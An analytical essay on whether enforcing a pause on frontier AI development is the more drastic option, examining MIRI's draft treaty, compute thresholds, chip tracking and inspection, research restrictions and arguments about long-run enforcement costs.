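# Whether Enforcing an AI Pause Makes Stopping the More Drastic Intervention

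## The argument that a halt is the active option

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause is any stop to their development, whether one company stops for a few weeks or governments stop everyone for decades. An enforced halt is a pause that relies on monitoring and penalties rather than developers' goodwill. People who disagree about whether governments should impose one often also disagree about what kind of choice it would be.

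Supporters of a halt tend to describe it as declining to take a risk. Some compare building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to Russian roulette, where stopping just means not pulling the trigger. Critics answer that if one company or state stopped, others would carry on, so halting development would take a worldwide programme of control. They therefore see a halt as the active choice, because development will continue if governments do nothing.

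Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, disagreed about this in New York in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks himself called the pause "a more blunt intervention", which he said was what remained after companies had blocked narrower technical rules for years.

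Other supporters describe a halt more as refraining from action. *What happens after we stop AI* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, lists the questions that people want answered before they will consider stopping, such as how long a stop would last and how anyone would decide to resume. It says that nobody needs to answer them before trying to stop. This position is easier to defend if stopping simply means not acting, which requires no plan, than if it means running a programme with inspectors and a budget.

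### Training, compute and chips

Developers train a frontier model with software that adjusts billions of numerical settings in the model, step by step, until its output fits a very large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that has drafted an international agreement to halt frontier development. Compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control, because it comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that fill large buildings. Datasets and algorithms are information,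 which one person can copy and send abroad in minutes.

Peter Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026), another MIRI paper, why chips are a good point of control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it afterwards. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers, and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. A government therefore has a much better chance of keeping a dangerous model out of use if it acts before the model is trained.

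Most proposals accordingly cap training compute as a proxy for what governments care about, a model's capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which uses the nuclear inspectorate and the non-proliferation treaty as models, gives the reason: people often learn what a system can do only after its developers have trained or even released it. But a developer knows the size of a training run before it begins.

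AI capability can keep rising under a ceiling on compute, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. For this reason, MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as chips. Peter Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

### The debate of 2023

The argument that a halt is the active option took shape in 2023. After an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked AI companies to pause for six months, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and careful reasoning. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises the debate. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was. Alexander sorts their positions into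 five: a simple pause of about six months (which nobody argued for), a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until a regulator is ready, a total stop, and no pause at all.

They agreed more about how a pause would work. Governments would ban models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as the amount used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They would monitor high-performance chips to enforce the ban at home, and would refuse to export chips to countries that did not join.

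Matthew Barnett (a different writer from Peter Barnett of MIRI) argued that this machinery could not stay modest. His *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) argues that a sufficiently long pause would need strong global coordination and probably a world government, that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join, and that upholding the pause could take a global police state. He supports this partly by analogy with tax havens. Governments would gain from a common minimum tax on capital, yet havens persist because each profits from staying out, and a country that stayed out of an AI pause would stand to gain far more. He adds that the argument can be taken either as a reason to think a long pause infeasible or as a measure of the harm that attempting one would do. Only the second reading bears on whether a halt is drastic, since the first concerns whether it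 would work.

Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, put the burden of proof on those who wanted one and thought that a successful treaty would involve some level of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favoured a pause tied to regulation, replied that most treaties do some good without achieving everything, and that none had led to tyranny so far. Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly, arguing that treaties fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work, and that even voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban once it applied to their own laptops. This is a fair point about politics, but it makes a halt less frightening by implying that the halt would be shorter. Alexander accepts that, and reports that most participants expected any pause to be temporary.

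### The premises

Critics usually make the argument piecemeal. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A halt to frontier AI development lasts only if someone enforces it.
2. Enforcement needs powers that governments do not have today, and possibly force.
3. An option that needs such powers is not the option of inaction.
4. It is also the option with the wider spread of possible outcomes.
5. So any presumption in favour of inaction, or of the status quo, counts against a halt.

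Each step can fail while the others stand.

The need for enforcement (premise 1) is well supported for rival states. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a worldwide "pacing" of frontier development that would require China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. This is one analyst's view of one American plan, and Beijing might respond differently to another. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues more generally that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

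This condition supports verification, meaning checks that the other parties are keeping an agreement, more firmly than it supports force. If a government would rather nobody built the next generation of AI than that everybody raced to build it, proof that its rival's data centres are idle may be all it needs to hold back. But if it would rather build while its rival holds back, only a penalty will keep it to the agreement.

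The evidence on new powers (premise 2) comes largely from people who want a halt to be possible, so it is hard to dismiss as scaremongering. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible measures that include tracking where AI researchers are and whom they work for, monitoring their computers, and imposing a worldwide moratorium on AI chip production. But the need for such powers makes a halt the more drastic option only if the alternative does not require them too. Peter Barnett holds that slowing AI development, or steering it towards safer methods, would take largely the same infrastructure as halting it, at least for a government that wants high assurance. The powers therefore distinguish a halt from unregulated development, but much less from development under strict rules.

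*Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* (2026), a LessWrong post by a supporter of stopping, argues that a treaty dismantling the supply chain for AI chips would be easier to enforce than any treaty that lets AI continue. The author grants that stopping is itself a form of regulation, but reasons that a state with chips could leave a treaty and misuse them within days, whereas if nobody had chips, a violator would first have to rebuild an industry, giving the other parties years to negotiate without a war. A commenter on the post objected that ease of enforcement is only one consideration, and that regulated AI might bring benefits worth the extra trouble. Taking apart the chip industry would also be an enormous exercise of state power, even if it left less for inspectors to do afterwards.

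### Three kinds of pause

How much enforcement a stop needs depends on who is stopping whom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates three cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

If a developer comes within reach of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) before its competitors do, it can pause and spend some or all of its lead on extra precautions. Nobody has to set up a regulator or an enforcement regime, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. The pause would also be short. Bostrom finds it unclear who is ahead at present and estimates that any lead is a few months.

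A government moratorium can last longer, because the law binds every developer in the country. It requires domestic enforcement, and Bostrom sees added dangers, such as a national security exemption that pushes AI work into the military sector.

An internationally agreed prohibition needs the most enforcement. The parties must verify compliance everywhere that somebody could build frontier AI, because otherwise development would continue in the least cooperative states or in the covert programmes of countries that had signed. Bostrom thinks that such a regime might carry some risk of leading towards global totalitarianism. He also describes a milder agreement, which would require nothing like a world government, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

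A long halt therefore lasts only if someone enforces it, but this is irrelevant to a brief halt by a leader. The argument applies most strongly to pauses lasting decades, and how serious that is depends on how much time safety work needs. Under a wide range of assumptions, Bostrom's models favour a pause of months or a few years once AGI is within reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Bostrom criticises, want a treaty of unlimited duration, and the argument applies in full to their proposal.

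### Five senses of "drastic"

Even a prohibition with inspectors and penalties requires only some people to act (premise 3). The official who inspects the data centre is acting, while an engineer who goes home when the ban takes effect is refraining from work. The phrase "stopping AI" covers both, so each side in the dispute can give a true description of the same policy. Whether the policy as a whole counts as action or inaction depends on whose choice is at issue and what would have happened otherwise.

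"Drastic" is a looser word still. It runs together at least five properties:

- Coerciveness: how far an option relies on penalties or force.
- Novelty: how little experience anyone has with it.
- Departure from trend: how much it changes the course that events were already taking.
- Variance: how widely its possible outcomes spread around their average.
- Irreversibility: how hard it is to undo.

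An enforced halt is by definition more coercive than unregulated development, and it departs further from the current trend. It is less clear which option is more novel. A halt would involve inspecting the world's data centres, which nobody has done, although arms inspectors have done comparable work at nuclear sites. Continued development could lead to superintelligence, which nobody has any experience of.

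None of this shows which option has the greater variance (premise 4). Coercion can narrow the range of outcomes, as a fire code does, and a careless experiment with a dangerous virus may widen it without coercing anyone. The claim that a halt is the bigger gamble because it needs force therefore requires separate evidence, which so far consists mostly of conflicting expert judgments. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and that he wants a pause on frontier algorithmic progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies down. To people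 with these expectations, carrying on is the drastic option. In the same discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thought it too early to pause. *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate halt in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that halting could itself raise the risk of an AI takeover.

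Critics draw much of their material here from Bostrom, including the fear of a "strong control apparatus" and of an overhang, in which chips and methods pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Yet Bostrom's central comparison does not fit premise 4. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette and likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with serious heart disease. The patient may die during the operation or gain many years, but without it will die soon and fairly predictably. Building is therefore the intervention, and it has the wider spread of outcomes. Bostrom still recommends it because the passive course is not safe either, with about 170,000 people dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes. However, the analogy compares building superintelligence with forgoing it, and leaves out whatever risks enforcement would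 add.

Each side can also argue that the other's choice would be hard to reverse. Matthew Barnett points out that Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which the government meant to last three months, became part of a permanent phase-out. Peter Barnett, however, considers developing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, since anyone can copy software and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A legislature can, at least in principle, repeal a ban, but it has no comparable way to recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

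The conclusion (premise 5) also depends on a presumption against the more drastic intervention. Bostrom's models compare expected years of life, and which option counts as the intervention makes no difference to that comparison. People who do hold a presumption usually hold it against one of the five properties. Someone who distrusts coercion has a reason to object to an enforced halt once they accept premises 1 and 2. But a person who mainly fears irreversible loss first has to know whether a ban or a dangerous model would be harder to undo, and they can't learn that from a list of enforcement powers.

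## What an enforced halt has to control

The lightest current proposal for slowing frontier AI would regulate a handful of companies and let development continue, while the heaviest would put foreign inspectors in data centres and outlaw some kinds of AI research. How drastic a halt looks depends partly on what controls it needs beyond strict regulation.

### Rules for a few companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed the September 2026 call for "pacing" with an outline of legislation at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

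Under the outline, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, traces this arrangement to bank supervision. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. If a model reached set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, the company could not train or deploy it.

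The testing rules come closest to a halt, because the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. An agency that refused every frontier run would have imposed a national halt using only these rules. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

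The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps to build a better one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the gain is small because a company continues its research during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates and the paper's are not independent, since both rest on the AI Futures Project's model, but they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

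Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) treats the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei considers even six weeks a real sacrifice when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That pressure is a reason to put the wait into law. A law would also need the embedded evaluators, because outsiders can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using.

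Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a different way to slow AI development, by setting common limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity generally goes with greater capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, though less than other methods, because companies could game the measure. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and does not capture improvements made outside the first stage of training.

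These rules would bind very few people. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had already proposed duties of testing, disclosure and outside evaluation in June. The Decoder reports that they would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and meet a further test, such as AI revenue above $500 million. They would not affect a university department or a start-up. Rules of this kind cannot produce a lasting halt because they would not affect developers in other countries either.

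### The tools that the companies' own staff asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) listed Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signers.

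The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* describes the request as preparation for future coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

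In the letter, the people who would have to obey a slowdown say that no one could currently enforce it across companies and countries. They do not say which tools are missing. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

### Limits on training

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more specific. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate the inspections and propose rule changes. Scher and colleagues say that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numbers are best guesses.

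The agreement sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

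A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The limit is meant to stop people from making large changes to these models.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. Anthropic's proposed duties would begin at ten times the ceiling. So the draft would forbid companies to repeat training runs they have already completed, as well as larger ones. Scher and colleagues chose the ceiling to leave a margin for better algorithms. People could keep using existing models.

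The middle band also gives the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power. Under the draft text, inspectors from both countries must be present at the site and approve the training run in writing, and either side may refuse. A university in Brazil or a hospital group in India would therefore need consent from both governments to train a medium-sized model. However, the commentary that accompanies the article describes the band as requiring reporting "but not approval". Negotiators would have to settle whether the band is a licensing system, as in the draft text, or something closer to a register.

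### Finding and gathering the chips

Enforcing a limit on training depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a facility that its government has declared. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one task.

Few private individuals own enough chips to reach the limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a shelf of old games consoles would fall far below it. But three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit, so the rule would apply to any university or firm that owns a few racks of modern equipment, as well as to AI companies.

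Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. They would have to account for all chips, even broken ones, until someone destroyed them under supervision.

The largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100s. Domestic authorities would have to find the smaller ones. They could search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to register. Large sites could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that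 the US government could take property for this purpose if it paid compensation.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory where they could not do so would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could cap the world's annual output. Tracking only new chips would be simpler, but enough chips are already in use to train a dangerous model.

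### Why sixteen chips

The limit comes from a calculation about time. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second (9.9 × 10¹⁴) in the 16-bit number format. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so a realistic but optimistic figure for their average output is half the maximum. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate, 16 chips reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and the ban's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in four years. Scher and colleagues give half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume an 8-bit format in which the chip works twice as fast. On either assumption, somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the reporting threshold within about two weeks but would need at least two years to break the ban.

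The limit on post-training is less secure. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or ten weeks in the 8-bit format. A project could practically run that long, so the chip limit alone would not stop a determined group from substantially modifying a downloaded model.

The calculation also shows which hidden sites would matter most. The table extends it to larger clusters, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic and half of maximum output. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard a cluster of about that size would be to find.

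| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easy |

The difficult case in the table is a cluster of 1,000 chips. It would have cost around $31 million in 2025, which many companies and nearly every government could afford, and it could complete a forbidden training run in just over three weeks. Inspectors might not find it, and how much that matters depends on what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can do. According to the paper, such a model would probably be harmless enough if trained with the algorithms of 2025.

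The 100,000-chip data centre at the other end of the table has a known location, but its owner could break the ban within hours. Annual visits would be useless there, so people or automated systems have to monitor the chips continuously.

### Watching what the chips do

Operators of a declared data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, which the agreement permits, or to train a new model, which it mostly prohibits. Inspectors would therefore have continuous physical access, and could install tamper-proof cameras and measure the flow of electricity, heat and data. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could rerun some of those jobs to check whether the results matched.

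Inspectors can make chips of little use for large-scale training, while still letting them serve customers, by allowing only slow cables between them. Thousands of chips training a model together must constantly exchange results, whereas chips running a finished model exchange much less. This restriction works with the algorithms of 2025, but new methods of training across slow connections would weaken it.

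If the technical body can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Wherever verification was immature, that default would also shut down services that nobody objects to. The draft's rules are looser for military and intelligence sites, where inspectors might have less access and rely more on automated checks. Some concession like this is probably unavoidable, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious reason to do so at a sensitive site.

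Two studies from 2025 supply much of the technical background. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The methods overlap deliberately, so that a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. But at the time, many of the devices did not exist or had not been seriously tested, and the paper warns that the whole system would need safeguards against abuse. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, gives a more hopeful assessment of readiness, concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

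The two findings are compatible because a method that needs no scientific breakthrough may still need years of engineering. Both findings cover many kinds of agreement, and a long worldwide halt is among the hardest to verify.

The task has also grown since Scher and colleagues wrote. They judged that the models available in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If a halt began now, inspectors would also have to consider what finished models were being asked to do, which Scher and colleagues regard as much harder to check than whether someone is training a new one.

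### Controls built into the chip

Continuous inspection would be less intrusive if the chips could do some of the reporting. Engineers have proposed three kinds of control.

In a location check, a chip returns a signed message to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Usage reporting records how much work a chip has done, and perhaps how many other chips it was connected to, and inspectors could compare this record with the owner's declaration. A remote limit goes furthest, because the chip would slow down or stop unless it received permission to continue. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it could not verify.

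None of this was ready for a treaty when Scher and colleagues wrote. They rely on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Onni Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that controls able to withstand a competent state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025 and thought development would still take two to five years. Manufacturers would then have to build the controls into new chips, which might take four years, or fit them to old ones, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two. On these figures, a government that began a halt in 2026 would depend on human inspectors for several years.

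Location checks are the most developed of the controls a halt would need. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it among three bills that Amodei supports. So a prominent opponent of a halt supports one of the controls it would need, in order to enforce export controls.

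Nvidia has objected strongly to compulsory controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its security chief David Reber argued that a permanent way to disable a chip would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Reber accepted optional software under the customer's control. Such software may help an honest owner spot stolen equipment, but it cannot enforce a halt, because a state that means to break a treaty will not install it.

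The security objection has merit regardless of Nvidia's commercial motives. A remote switch that works on most of the world's AI chips would be an extremely attractive target for attackers, and hospitals and banks might depend on those chips. In-person inspections are slower and more inconvenient, but nobody can use them to shut down a thousand data centres at once.

### Nuclear and chemical inspection

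Arms control gives some idea of the size of the job. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

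Inspection is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. In the mid-2020s the IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards, and the whole annual budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was around €80 million. Together, these budgets would have bought about 8,000 H100 chips. Even an inspectorate ten times as expensive would cost less per year than the chips in one of the largest data centres of 2025. Most of the expense of a halt comes from giving up the AI that would otherwise be built.

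But the comparison makes AI inspection look easier than it is. Nuclear inspectors follow a physical material that they can weigh, sample and seal, and a country needs time to turn it into a weapon. A chip looks the same whatever it is doing and can change tasks in seconds. The better precedents for continuous supervision are domestic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is on site. Both industries operate under this supervision, and few people would call either arrangement a police state. But neither has to give inspectors from a rival power access to its trade secrets and the authority to refuse permission.

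### Limits on research

The research rules are the hardest part of the draft to describe as ordinary regulation because they concern what people know, while the controls discussed so far concern things that large organisations own.

The agreement restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its capabilities or cut the computing power it needs;
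- ways of training AI across scattered sites or outside the monitored facilities;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which states must monitor, and a banned one. States must also prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

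The authors say they dislike limiting research, but they see no other way to stop better algorithms from undermining the ceiling on training. Their reasoning is sound for a halt lasting decades but much weaker for a one-year halt. Amodei's plan doesn't ban publication, so research limits are a better sign than chip tracking that a proposal is for a long halt rather than strict regulation.

Democracies have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. Export rules also held back private work on cryptography until 1996. But the atomic secrets began inside a government programme, while the main ideas of modern AI are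 already in published papers and in the heads of people all over the world, so a ban could only stop those people from learning more.

Scher and colleagues would begin with funding and publication, because they think most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job. They are probably right, and this would make the ban less harsh in practice than on paper, since few people would need to go to prison if journals refused the papers and companies closed the teams. But penalties would still have to be severe enough to deter those who persisted. Scher and colleagues suggest the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for disclosing atomic secrets with treasonous intent, as a possible template.

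### Researchers, informants and suspicious sites

To check that the research had stopped, governments would have to monitor individual researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, with the researcher's own government present. States could also track where these people were and who employed them, and place auditors in organisations whose work was close to the restricted topics.

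The number of people an enforced halt would affect depends on whom it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, though only a few thousand may be crucial. Tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. A small agency could watch 5,000 people, but watching everyone able to contribute would require something like the surveillance state that critics fear.

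One proposed precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It is a gentler model than an enforced halt might suggest, because it relied on offering scientists jobs and contacts abroad. Governments could do the same for AI researchers who lost their work to a halt, and might then need less monitoring.

Whistleblowers are the other source of information about people. Anyone who reported a hidden data centre or a banned project in good faith would be protected from dismissal and prosecution, and member states would offer asylum to informants and their families. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports. Unlike most of the enforcement measures, these protections expand individual rights. They also exploit a weakness of secret projects, because many of the people needed to run one may fear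 what they are building.

Under the MIRI draft, a credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, for which the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 of these a year. However, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. To compensate, the MIRI draft lets both powers run their own intelligence operations and see everything that the technical body collects. The United States and China would therefore rely more on their own intelligence than on the agreement's inspectors to check each other's compliance.

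Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, because it would need many researchers and chips. They concede that a few people looking for an alternative to today's methods on commonly available computers would be much harder to detect. The ban on such work, the most intrusive rule in the agreement, would therefore also be the hardest for governments to verify.

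## Whether a long halt needs ever closer surveillance

The MIRI draft bases its limits on what chips and algorithms could do in 2025. Both keep improving, so each year a developer needs less money to train a system of a given ability. Matthew Barnett's case against a long halt rests largely on this trend. He argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a forbidden system would eventually become so cheap to train that people all over the world could do it, and that plausibly only a global police state could then stop them. He applies this to halts lasting more than a few decades and says the conclusion is uncertain.

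### The falling cost of a forbidden system

Barnett's argument starts with the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the human brain's computing power, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so Barnett infers that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2023 that amount of computing cost around $1 million.

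Two trends then push the cost down. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Algorithms improve faster: Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. Barnett does not write down a formula, but these figures fit a simple one:

cost after t years = starting cost × 2^(−t/a) × 2^(−t/b)

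Here a is the number of years in which chip prices halve, and b is the number of years in which the compute needed halves. With a starting cost of $1 million, a = 2.5 and b = 0.75, ten years bring the cost to

$1,000,000 × 1/16 × 1/10,300 ≈ $6.

This result is too dramatic to take literally. The starting figure already assumes algorithms that learn as efficiently as the brain, so a $6 system would have to learn about ten thousand times more efficiently than a person. Barnett sees little reason why AI could not become cheaper to train than a brain, since brains did not evolve to be cheap for modern industry to produce, but that does not show that the cost could fall that far.

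Current algorithms are also much less efficient than the brain. By mid-2025, developers had trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but none met Barnett's definition of advanced AI, which is AI that can cheaply automate nearly all intellectual work. When a commenter objected that the estimate assumes algorithms as good as human learning, Barnett replied that he had only claimed it would be possible eventually.

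The formula is more useful if it starts from something a large company could do now. Suppose a dangerous training run costs $1 billion with current methods. At Barnett's rates, the cost would fall to $1 million in just under six years. A government would at first be looking for a huge data centre, but by then the project might fit in a basement.

One successful training run could be enough to defeat a halt, because anyone with a copy of the trained system could run it without repeating the training. Barnett thinks such a system might run on consumer devices, since a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses only 12 watts. Enforcement would therefore have to stop the richest group that could stay hidden, and it might fail long before the average household could afford to train one.

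### Newer estimates

Barnett's price for computing has held up well. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations in the 16-bit format. Electricity and staff would add to the cost of the chips, so $1 million is still a reasonable round number.

His rate of algorithmic progress is out of date because it comes from programs that classify images. Scher and colleagues use an estimate for language models from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, in which the compute needed falls to a third each year, or halves every 7.6 months.

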